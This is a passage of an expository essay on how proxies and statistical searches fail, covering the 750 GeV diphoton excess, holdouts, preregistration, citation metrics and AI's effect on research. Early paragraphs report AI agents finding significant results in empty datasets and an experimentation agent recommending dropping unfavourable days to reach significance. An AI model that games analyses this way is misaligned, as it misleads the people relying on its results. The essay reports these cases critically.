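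An agent might also search for the answer it expects. Miao and colleagues gave agents short statements of belief for or against immigration and had them analyse survey data on support for the welfare state. The two groups of agents reached opposing conclusions, with a gap 72 per cent as large as the one between human research teams with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relation, a smaller gap remained. Across this and three other questions, 86 per cent of the agents' analyses passed an AI review for major errors.

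This effect may already be out of date. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced it with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) also found little change after attempts to bias two agents. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for one agent and from 3 to 4 for the other. Yet Luna, which was unaffected by the statements of belief, is the model that found something significant in almost every empty dataset. Apparently, a model can be unaffected by a hint about which answer to give and still search for an impressive one.

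In commercial use, the pressure to find a significant result often comes from the person requesting the analysis. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse online experiments, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. Some staff asked whether any seven-day period had a significant result, or whether the agent could find a valid reason to drop a date that prevented one. Such requests occasionally worked, and in a number of sessions the agent itself recommended removing the unfavourable days.

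## What careful experimental practice can contain

A company that reports the one good week out of ten misleads people mainly because they don't know about the other nine. If they know how large the search was, they can allow for it. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025, and the chance of at least one false positive falls from 64 per cent to just under 5 per cent. The correction reduces regressional failure because, although the errors in the data are as large as before, people are less likely to mistake the luckiest result for a discovery. It also makes real effects harder to find. A test that would detect an effect half the time at the usual threshold will detect it only 14 per cent of the time at the stricter one.

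### Correcting for the size of a search

Particle physicists often look for a new particle without knowing its mass. If the particle decays into two photons, they can calculate its mass from the photons' energies and directions. They plot the masses from many collisions, and a new particle should appear as a bump on the smooth curve that ordinary processes produce. They state the strength of a bump in sigma, or standard deviations of a normal distribution. Chance alone produces an excess of at least 3 sigma about one time in 740, and of at least 5 sigma about one time in 3.5 million. The *local* significance reflects the chance of such an excess at one particular mass, and the *global* significance the chance of one anywhere in the range searched.

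In December 2015, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, both reported an excess of photon pairs with a mass near 750 GeV. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) reports a local significance of 3.9 sigma, meaning that, without a new particle, an excess at least this strong at that particular mass and width would have a chance of about 1 in 21,000. But the search had covered masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and many possible widths for the bump. To find the global significance, the physicists simulated a large number of datasets with no new particle in them, ran the full search on each one and noted its strongest bump. In nearly 2 per cent of these datasets, that bump was at least as strong as the real one, which corresponds to a global significance of only 2.1 sigma.

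The global probability is about 370 times the local one, a ratio physicists call the trial factor. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, showed that it grows in proportion to the local significance and found a quick way to estimate it. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, explain that assessing a 5-sigma bump directly would take around ten million simulated datasets. Theory predicts how quickly bumps become rarer as they get higher, so physicists can count the low ones in about a hundred datasets and extrapolate.

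CMS had a weaker bump. The CMS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions*, put its local significance at 3.4 sigma after including data from 2012, and *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015) gives the global significance as 1.6 sigma. Some theorists were more confident. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) considered the two experiments together and called the excess "strong evidence for new physics". Combining them was defensible, because once one experiment suggests a mass, the other needs to look only there, and its local significance needs little correction.

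The figures also depended on how physicists drew the smooth curve under the bump. Davis, Fairbairn and colleagues (2016), in *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation in the ATLAS Run 2*, used a more flexible curve than ATLAS had, and the local significance fell from 3.9 to 2 sigma. (They chose their curve after seeing the bump, so they had some of the same freedom they were criticising.)

In 2016 ATLAS recorded almost four times as much data as in 2015. A real particle as prominent as the 2015 bump would have raised the combined significance above 7 sigma. But Lenzi (2016) reported in *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* that the new data showed no significant excess at that mass. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016) reports the same result for CMS.

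| Experiment and data | Strongest excess near 750 GeV, local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 2015 | 3.9 sigma | 2.1 sigma |
| CMS, 2012 and 2015 | 3.4 sigma | 1.6 sigma |
| ATLAS, 2015 and 2016 | 2.3 sigma | below 1 sigma |
| CMS, 2016 | none | none |

The strongest bump in the new CMS data was at 620 GeV. Its local significance was 2.4 or 2.7 sigma, depending on the type of particle assumed, and its global significance was below 1 sigma.

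Chance alone produces a result of at least 2.1 sigma in about one search in 56, and physicists at the collider carry out hundreds of searches. It is unclear how many of these a correction should include. Grosso and colleagues point out that a 3-sigma bump may look remarkable to a student who has done one analysis and unremarkable to the head of an experiment who oversees them all. Physicists usually correct only for the search described in the paper and rely on the 5-sigma threshold for discoveries to allow for the others. Arthur Rosenfeld argued for a threshold about that high in 1968. He estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, enough for several 4-sigma flukes a year but only one 5-sigma fluke about every 35 years.

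People can game the correction by understating how much they searched. They may narrow the range after seeing where the bump is, or leave out analyses they would have tried if the first one had failed. When a group of physicists claimed evidence for a particle at 151 GeV, they used a trial factor of 5. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) calculated a factor of about 12, which still left a significance of 3.5 sigma. It added that the choice of datasets and tests may also have depended on the data, and that nobody could correct for this without knowing the original analysis plan. Machine-learning searches make the problem harder, because a flexible model can respond to a fluctuation anywhere in the data without anyone listing the places searched.

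### Keeping some data back

Researchers who can't easily get new data often set aside part of their existing data at the start. They explore the rest and use the part they set aside, the holdout, only to check the result. Luck in the holdout doesn't affect which hypothesis they choose, so it is as likely to count against the hypothesis as for it. A holdout therefore protects against regressional failure even if nobody knows how many hypotheses they tried.

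Testing on held-out data works fully only the first time. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst trying to predict a yes-or-no label from 10,000 variables, all unrelated to it. She has 10,000 cases to explore and another 10,000 in the holdout. She picks 500 variables that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, combines them into one predictor and tests it on the holdout. The predictor appears to be right over 63 per cent of the time, but on new data it is right only 50 per cent.

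In 10,000 cases, chance correlations are typically around 0.01, and the ones that pass her check average about 0.015 in the holdout. One such correlation is useless, but 500 of them, each counted in the direction that fits the holdout, add up to about 7.5, compared with a random variation of √500, or about 22. That gets 63 per cent of the holdout cases right. Her first check had picked out variables that correlated by chance in the holdout, so the second was no longer independent.

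Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which limits how much the analyst learns about the holdout. She can ask any number of questions of the form "what is the average of this quantity?", such as how often a predictor is right. For each question:

1. The program calculates the answer in both sets.
2. If the answers differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, she gets the answer from the data she has already explored. She learns only that it held up.
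3. If they differ by more, she gets the holdout's answer with some random noise added, and the program deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, the program stops answering.

In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the predictor's reported accuracy within about 4 percentage points of the truth. In a second simulation, where 20 of the variables did help predict the label, the analyst still found a good predictor. Both simulations used looser settings than the proof requires. With a holdout of n cases, the analyst can ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number that use up the budget grows more slowly than n².

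The budget can still run out, and no efficient method can avoid this in general. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) considers an analyst who asks what share of a population has some property, sees the answer and then chooses the next question. A program must answer accurately using only a random sample of n cases. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the program can answer exponentially many by reporting the shares in its sample. But if each question may depend on earlier answers, no efficient program can stay accurate for n^(3+o(1)) questions, or roughly n³. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to around n², which is about as many questions as efficient programs can already handle.

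In the proof, the analyst asks questions whose answers gradually reveal who is in the sample. She can then ask about a property that is common in the sample but rare in the population, such as being one of the people she has identified.

The result assumes, as modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that the program must run in a reasonable time. Each case must have enough variables that the possible combinations far outnumber the cases, as in genetic studies with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome. Steinke and Ullman show that even unlimited computing power doesn't help if the number of variables grows as fast as the square of the number of cases. The analyst in the proof also knows the true population and tries to make the program fail. Scientists don't know the truth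 beforehand and seldom want wrong answers, so a holdout may last much longer for them.

Hardt and Ullman suggest that the difficulty of preventing false discoveries in collaborative research "may be inherent", but their theorem concerns a fixed sample. Collecting new data lets researchers reliably test more hypotheses, because chance patterns in the new data cannot have influenced any hypothesis proposed beforehand. The 2016 collisions could therefore settle a dispute that further analysis of the 2015 collisions could not.

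Fresh data from the same source don't protect against faults in the source. If a miscalibrated detector had caused the bump at 750 GeV, the same detector would probably have produced it again in 2016. A holdout is also easy to abuse. Researchers can look at it early or keep dividing the data in new ways until the check succeeds.

### Committing to a plan

Preregistration gives researchers fewer chances to select a lucky result, because they record their hypotheses and analyses, usually in a public registry, before seeing the data. Readers can also compare the plan with the published paper.

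*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Researchers had registered the main outcome in advance for none of the 30 trials published before 2000 and for all 25 published later. Of the earlier trials, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, and one, the arrhythmia trial, found harm. Only 2 of the later trials found a benefit.

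Because registration and date coincide exactly, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that the later trials used tougher comparisons, since about 60 per cent of trials in both periods used a placebo, but they don't claim that registration caused the decline. Their most direct evidence is that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, some measure of heart health other than the main outcome improved significantly. Nearly half of these trials could therefore have reported a success if they hadn't committed to one main outcome.

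Some journals go further and offer Registered Reports. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, if the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now use it. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) describes an earlier version in a parapsychology journal of the 1970s. The promise to publish removes much of the reason for p-hacking. It also stops journals from rejecting papers because their results are negative.

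Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, or to repeat findings they already doubt, which could explain part of the gap. But when Scheel and colleagues left out direct replications, the figure for Registered Reports rose only to 50 per cent.

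Preregistration without a promise to publish seems to change less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding Registered Reports, with 193 similar studies that had no registered plan. The average share of positive results was 69 per cent with preregistration and 68 per cent without, though the preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants instead of 116. The comparison may hide a difference, because it included only the planned hypotheses in the preregistered studies but nearly every test in the others, including minor ones that researchers had little reason to p-hack. Researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful anyway. Still, the result suggests that much of the effect of Registered Reports comes from the journal's promise to publish.

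A preregistered plan protects only the analyses it covers, and it can be so vague that it rules out very little. In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues, including Brian Nosek, published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*. Four laboratories had found 16 new effects between them, then repeated their own and one another's experiments. The replications succeeded 86 per cent of the time, which Protzko and colleagues attributed to careful practices such as large samples and preregistration. They also said they had preregistered all of their analyses.

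The paper's claim of preregistration was false. The individual experiments had registered plans, but the analysis supporting the claim in the title did not. The project began as a study of whether effects shrink when people keep repeating an experiment. The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, retracted the paper in September 2024, partly on the grounds that the authors had chosen outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The authors agreed that the statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the other criticisms. Reviewers evidently accepted the statement without checking it. Critics could check it because the team had put its plans and earlier drafts in a public archive.

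A departure from the plan needn't mislead anyone if researchers disclose it. After registering their own study, Van den Akker and colleagues decided to leave out hypotheses that predicted no effect. They explained why and reported the result with and without them, which was almost the same.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo explains why the same data can be good evidence after one procedure and poor evidence after another. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*. This means that the result agrees with the claim, and that the test would very probably have given a result that fit the claim less well if the claim were false.

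Suppose a researcher plans one test of a treatment that doesn't work. With a threshold of 0.05, the claim that it works has a 95 per cent chance of failing. If she instead measures 20 independent outcomes and claims an effect on any that are significant, her claim has only a 36 per cent chance of failing. The p-value she reports may be the same in both cases, but the second test is much less severe. Correcting for multiple comparisons, holdouts and preregistration make a false claim more likely to fail.

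Bayesian critics object that severity doesn't account for how plausible a claim was before it was tested. In the earlier example with 1,000 hypotheses, nearly half of the significant results were false even without p-hacking. Mayo replies that the share of true hypotheses in a pool doesn't show how well anyone has tested a particular one. This is a fair point about assessing a single experiment, but anyone deciding whether to rely on its result still has to consider how plausible the claim was beforehand.

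A claim can be wrong for reasons other than chance. An experiment may give a tiny p-value and still be a weak test of the researcher's claim, because the instrument may be responding to something other than what it is meant to measure.

### Testing the measure itself

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the idea its standard treatment in 1955. Researchers can't directly observe a person's true level of anxiety, so they check whether scores on an anxiety questionnaire relate to other things as a theory of anxiety predicts. In 1959 Campbell, the author of Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske proposed testing validity by measuring several traits, each by several methods. Scores from two methods of measuring anxiety should correlate more strongly than scores from an anxiety questionnaire and a shyness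 questionnaire. If they don't, the questionnaire scores may mostly reflect how people answer questionnaires.

Even temperature once had this problem, as Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it gets warmer, but checking whether it expands evenly seems to require a thermometer that is already accurate. Thermometers filled with different liquids give different readings, even if each is marked 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling point, with equal degrees in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads about 44 and a water thermometer about 26.

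In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is reliable, different thermometers of that type should agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when they held different amounts of air. This was a good reason to prefer them, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly, since they could all have shared the same error. Later physicists defined temperature through the theory of heat and used that definition to correct the air thermometer.

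The history of the thermometer shows that scientists can improve a proxy without direct access to its target. People used their sense of hot and cold to judge the first crude thermometers, then came to trust thermometers enough to correct their senses. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Temperature was a favourable case, because heat doesn't respond to being measured and few people gain from a false reading.

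Averaging independent measures of the same quantity also reduces regressional failure. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options had an average true value of 2.3. Averaging four independent measurements of each option cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises this figure to 2.9. Averaging cannot remove error that the measurements share, so if half of the error variance is common to all of them, that half remains however many are taken. For example, ten questionnaires that all give higher scores to the same style of answering will produce similar results with the same bias.

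Randomisation exposes causal failure, as it did in the arrhythmia trial, because the groups then differ only by chance, apart from the treatment and whatever goes with it. Blinding hides who got which treatment, which limits how far people's hopes and interests, including those they are unaware of, can affect the results. Patients often undo the blinding by guessing their treatment from its side effects, and researchers can undo the randomisation by excluding inconvenient patients afterwards.

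Physicists have used blinding on themselves. Grosso and colleagues recall a 1960s program by G. Lynch that hid an experimenter's real plot among a hundred simulated ones with no particle in them. The first experimenter to try it judged two of the simulated plots significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

All these methods protect against problems that somebody has thought of. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* that the real problem is usually one that nobody anticipated. He once worked for a start-up that tested which changes to its sign-up pages attracted more users. Server records later showed that page-loading delays mattered far more than anything the company had tested. Some of its most successful changes had worked by hiding a delay. Moving a screen, for example, could give users something to look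 at before they reached the slow one.

Wentworth concludes that an experiment that tests one yes-or-no question usually reveals almost nothing about what the experimenter meant to study. He recommends recording as much as possible, using tools such as microscopes and server logs, so that researchers can notice things they hadn't thought to ask about. Edward Jenner's smallpox trial led to one vaccine. The next came almost a century later, when Louis Pasteur was studying bacteria under a microscope, and several more soon followed.

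He overstates the case against yes-or-no experiments. The arrhythmia trial was one, and its result was surprising and very important even though nobody knew how the drugs were killing people. This was possible because the trial counted deaths, which were what doctors cared about. His warning applies more strongly when the measured outcome is a proxy for something else, as clicks on a page were for users' interest in its content.

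Wentworth, who posts online as johnswentworth, also argues that science is possible even though so many things might affect a result. Early scientists studying a sled on a slope could not rule out the weather, the phase of the moon or a curse on the hill. But if they got the same speed every time by holding about a dozen things constant, they learned that the billions of others hardly mattered. This holds only for things that varied between trials. Gravity was the same in every trial, so the trials don't show how fast a sled would go on the moon.

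One reader objected that measuring more things also produces more chance correlations. This look-elsewhere effect is a serious problem if researchers treat whatever they notice as a finding, but much less of one if they treat it as a suggestion and then test it. Wentworth quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's story of an experimenter who wanted rats to choose a door by its position in a corridor, but they kept going back to the door where they had last found food. He painted the doors alike, disguised the smell of the food and covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't see the laboratory lights, but they could still tell which door it was. Eventually he suspected that they recognised the sound of the floor under their feet, so he laid the corridor on sand, and they could no longer find the door.

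## Publication counts, citations and scientific careers

Feynman added that later researchers never cited the rat experimenter's work, because he had discovered only what one must do to learn about rats, and nothing about the rats themselves. A university that judged him by his citations would have rated him poorly. Universities and funders can't directly observe how much a scientist adds to knowledge, so they use papers and citations as proxies, which affect who gets a job.

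The pressure to score well on these proxies has grown. Evolutionary biologists hired as junior researchers by CNRS, the French national research organisation, in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications, while those hired in 2013 had an average of 22. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, take this as a sign of intense competition, though scientists also share authorship more often now.

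### What happened to the h-index

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005. It is the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. The index is easy to game. Smaldino and McElreath describe researchers who showed this by writing six fake papers under an invented name, filling them with citations to their own work and posting them on a university server. The researchers' h-indices on Google Scholar rose dramatically.

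Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, checked whether the index still identifies the scientists whom their peers admire. For the 1,000 most-cited researchers in each of four fields, they compared rankings by h-index with rankings by awards, such as Nobel Prizes and academy memberships. Their correlation measure is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In physics, the correlation stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average over all four fields and two citation databases fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019.

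Gaming may have had little to do with this decline. Large physics collaborations list every member as an author of every paper, and each paper counts fully towards every member's h-index. The average number of co-authors per paper among the highly cited physicists rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019. The decline remained when Koltun and Hafner left out everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper, so they link it to a broader change in authorship. Their data can't show whether scientists added co-authors to raise their h-index or because their research needed bigger teams. If research needed bigger teams, the index would have become less informative even if nobody had used it for hiring. Awards are also only a proxy for scientific merit, and we can learn little from a study of the most-cited researchers about how well the index works among ordinary job applicants.

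### How careful methods can die out

Rewarding papers can damage science even if no scientist responds to the reward. Smaldino and McElreath show this with a simulation in which nobody cheats or changes methods to get ahead. They compare the process to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks became longer because long-necked animals had more offspring, and not because any giraffe stretched. The simulation has 100 laboratories, each with a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. At each step:

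1. Each laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so more careful laboratories do fewer studies.
2. One new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory with power W gets a false positive with probability W / (1 + (1 − W)e).
3. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.
4. The oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The most successful of another random ten founds a new one, which copies its methods with small random changes.

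The table shows what these rules imply for a laboratory with a power of 0.8 that tests only new hypotheses.

| Effort | Studies per 100 steps | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In the simulation, all laboratories start with an effort of 75, but the least careful ones publish far more and so have more successors. Over time, effort falls sharply and most published findings become false.

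Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to the model, under conditions that favoured it. Journals published every replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort fell more slowly but still ended up near the minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. A simpler version with only two types of laboratory, careful and careless, helps to explain this. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but the highest scores still went to careless ones that had escaped detection by luck. The most successful of ten laboratories founds each new one, so selection favours these lucky laboratories.

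The penalty is probably also weaker than it looks. Replicators choose at random from up to a million recent results. A hundred laboratories can publish at most 100 results per step, so a million results take at least 10,000 steps to build up. A laboratory lasts about 100 steps, so once the literature is that large, only about 1 per cent of replications can test the work of a laboratory that still exists. The simulation is weak evidence of what would happen if researchers promptly replicated the work of people still looking for jobs.

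The model also assumes that carelessness never causes a laboratory to miss a true effect. As evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was only 24 per cent and showed no sign of rising, despite decades of advice to use larger samples. This fits their claim that better methods don't help scientists' careers, but the model predicts that methods get worse, and power didn't fall. They accept that hiring committees also consider the quality of a scientist's work and the esteem of colleagues, and that this may be enough to keep standards high in some fields.

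### Why it can pay to rush

The philosopher Remco Heesen considers a single scientist who does respond to rewards. Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, supposes that she cares only about credit and must decide how sure to be of a result before publishing it. If she waits until the probability that it will hold up is p, she completes λ(p) studies a year. Her expected credit per year is

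λ(p) × [β p cₐ + α (1 − p) cₑ]

where β is the chance that reviewers accept a correct result, α is the chance that they accept a wrong one, and cₐ and cₑ are the credit she gets for each. The value of her work to society follows the same formula, with the social value of correct and wrong results in place of the credit.

For example, let λ(p) be 1 − p², and suppose reviewers accept 80 per cent of correct results and 40 per cent of wrong ones. A correct result, if published, earns one unit of credit and has one unit of social value. A wrong one, if published, earns half a unit of credit and does half a unit of harm. The scientist then gets the most credit by publishing when she is 48 per cent sure, but society benefits most if she waits until she is 65 per cent sure. By publishing earlier, she completes a third more studies and earns 10 per cent more credit, but her work is worth 18 per cent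 less to society.

Heesen proves that the credit-maximising p is never higher than the socially best one. The proof assumes that each further gain in certainty takes longer than the last and that complete certainty is out of reach. It also assumes that reviewers sometimes accept wrong results, and that those results earn more credit than they are worth to society. The model contains no race to be first, no p-hacking and no preference for positive results, so removing those would not remove the incentive to rush. If reviewers never accepted a wrong result, the two values of p would be equal. In the example, both would be 58 per cent, because waiting for near-certainty would leave too little time for other work.

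"Inevitable" in Heesen's title refers to the direction of the problem, whose size can vary. If a wrong result in the example earned only a tenth of a unit of credit and did no harm, the scientist would publish at 56 per cent and society would prefer 58 per cent. Heesen agrees that real scientists also care about things other than credit, but thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if their other motives exactly cancelled the incentive to rush.

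Rewarding scientists with credit has advantages too. Heesen discusses an argument by the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens that the desire for credit leads scientists to divide up the work sensibly. Suppose 90 scientists can choose between two methods of solving a problem, one with a 60 per cent chance of working and the other with a 30 per cent chance, and one person using a successful method gets the credit. If everybody picks the better method, the problem has a 60 per cent chance of being solved. But scientists who want credit will move to the less crowded method until 60 are using the first and 30 the second, which gives everyone the same chance of credit. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is then 72 per cent.

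Credit also encourages scientists to disclose results, since they can't get credit for a discovery they keep secret. But credit gives them less reason to share unfinished ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He fears that mathematicians will stop telling one another about promising directions.

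### When the measure changes the goal

In both models, scientists' goals stay fixed. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that measures can change them, a process he calls *value capture*. People begin with rich and subtle values, enter an institution that offers a simplified and usually numerical version of them, and let that version guide their decisions. A biologist who wanted to understand cells may come to care mainly about her citation count. Unlike someone who games a measure, she may no longer notice that the measure differs from her original goal, and so may lose the other motives that would have kept her from rushing.

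The biologist Milind Watve argued in 2024 that academic proxies are complementary, meaning that different people and institutions push one another's proxies towards failure. For example, a researcher wants more papers, a journal that charges authors a fee earns more by publishing them, and a university can use them to rise in the rankings, so none of the three has much reason to object if the papers are poor. Watve also describes outsiders who exploit these proxies for profit. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much of the damage comes from this mutual support and how much each proxy would cause alone.

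### Papers without research

*Paper mills* are businesses that sell fraudulent papers, or places on their author lists, to people who need publications. They advertise fairly openly, and *BuyTheBy* (2026) is a dataset of 18,710 of their advertisements, with 51,812 dated prices. The extent of the trade is harder to measure. *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026) reports that a classifier flagged 9.87 per cent of 2.65 million cancer papers as textually similar to known paper-mill products. This figure is not an estimate of fraud, because the classifier was 91 per cent accurate, and if it misjudges 9 per cent of honest papers, it would flag about 9 per cent even if paper mills didn't exist.

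AI has made it easier to produce a paper without a paper mill. In *What is biology research for?*, an October essay in *PLOS Biology*, Blekhman (2026) notes that monthly submissions to one large preprint server have nearly doubled since late 2022. Some of this growth continues an older trend, but he thinks automated writing is needed to explain the acceleration. A paper used to be some evidence of research because producing it took effort, and along the way a student might learn something or a team might build a dataset. In a passage quoted by Turner (2026) in *What Counts as Impact?*, Blekhman writes that the paper "has come loose from the science it was meant to represent".

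Heesen's model assumes that cutting more corners saves less and less time, partly because a paper takes time to write however little research went into it. If AI does the writing in an afternoon, this limit would be much weaker, and the model suggests that producing many poor papers would become more rewarding. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) forecasts that AI agents could produce as many fraudulent papers in a day as a human paper mill does in a year.

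AI also helps people who do real research. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, describes a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI tools published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. The range of topics scientists studied narrowed. More productive scientists may adopt AI sooner, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference. But a committee that counts papers will still favour scientists who use them.

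Some scientists doubt that much has been lost. Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the work of science*, argues that paper counts and journal prestige were poor proxies long before AI, and that we can tell little about whether research is good from whether AI was involved. Both points may be right, but a poor proxy still gets worse when the work that supported it is no longer necessary.

### Famous problems as a proxy for understanding

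Mathematicians disagree about whether something similar has happened to problem-solving. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. According to Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, they published the declaration in September, a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

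Solving famous problems used to work as a proxy for mathematical understanding because mathematicians usually had to find new ideas to solve them, and others then spent years simplifying and teaching those ideas. AI can supply a solution without people doing this work. If understanding came mainly from the work, this is causal failure, because producing more solutions with AI won't produce as much understanding.

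Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, has benefited from that work. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. He still didn't sign the letter, because he, like many mathematicians, sees solving problems as the aim and understanding as a very important means. On this view, an AI proof achieves the aim directly.

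Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two other objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages. He thinks that formally verified AI proofs add to what mathematicians can use, and that learning that a famous problem was easier than it seemed is a discovery. M. Levent Doğan agrees with the declaration that understanding is what matters, but says that mathematicians built institutions that reward output and can hardly blame machines for producing it efficiently.

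Open problems are a good measure of how well an AI system proves theorems, because nobody has a solution for the system to memorise and a computer can check a formal proof. They are a much poorer measure of how much people learn from the proofs.

### Do reforms work?

In 2013 the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment asked universities and funders to stop judging individual scientists by the impact factor of the journals they publish in, which is roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent papers receive. Turner, who serves on a tenure committee, writes that his colleagues know both impact factors and paper counts are flawed but still use them. This is one person's account, but it suggests that agreeing with the principle isn't enough to change a committee's habits.

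A better formula might help. Koltun and Hafner tested h-frac, a version of the h-index that first divides each paper's citations by its number of authors. Its average correlation with awards was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019, while the ordinary h-index's correlation declined. It would also remove the reward for adding authors who contribute little. But universities had not adopted h-frac on a large scale, so these results don't show how well it would track awards if careers depended on it.

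Registered Reports have a better record of getting negative results published, but publishing them would not solve the whole problem. If journals in Smaldino and McElreath's model accepted every result, the least careful laboratory would publish 1.6 times as many papers as one with an effort of 75, instead of almost nine times as many. It would still publish more because it finishes more studies.

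Heesen considers limiting how many papers a scientist may publish each year, which would weaken the incentive to rush. But the right limit would differ between scientists, and too strict a limit would make them work too slowly. Stricter reviewing would let fewer errors through, but it might reject more good work.

Other reforms are still proposals. *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022) recommends rewarding scientists for replication, which is nobody's responsibility. The Transmitter's *The next unit of science* describes OpenEval, a system that breaks papers into claims and assesses the evidence for each. Its developers ran it on about 16,000 papers from the journal *eLife*, which shows that the method is feasible but not that it would improve hiring. If committees counted well-supported claims, scientists could raise their scores by making many safe and trivial ones.

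Turner suggests that committees ask what each item on a candidate's CV achieved, using Blekhman's list of goals for biology: explaining living systems, improving health, building shared resources, training students and keeping the public's trust. This would be harder to game than a count, but it depends on the committee's judgement and takes much longer. Smaldino and McElreath point out that committees use simple numbers partly because they don't have time for a longer review.

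## Targets in government and organisations

Governments and companies, like hiring committees, manage by simple numbers, and for much the same reason. They also use past data to predict a new policy's effects, and these predictions can fail because people respond to the policy. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976).

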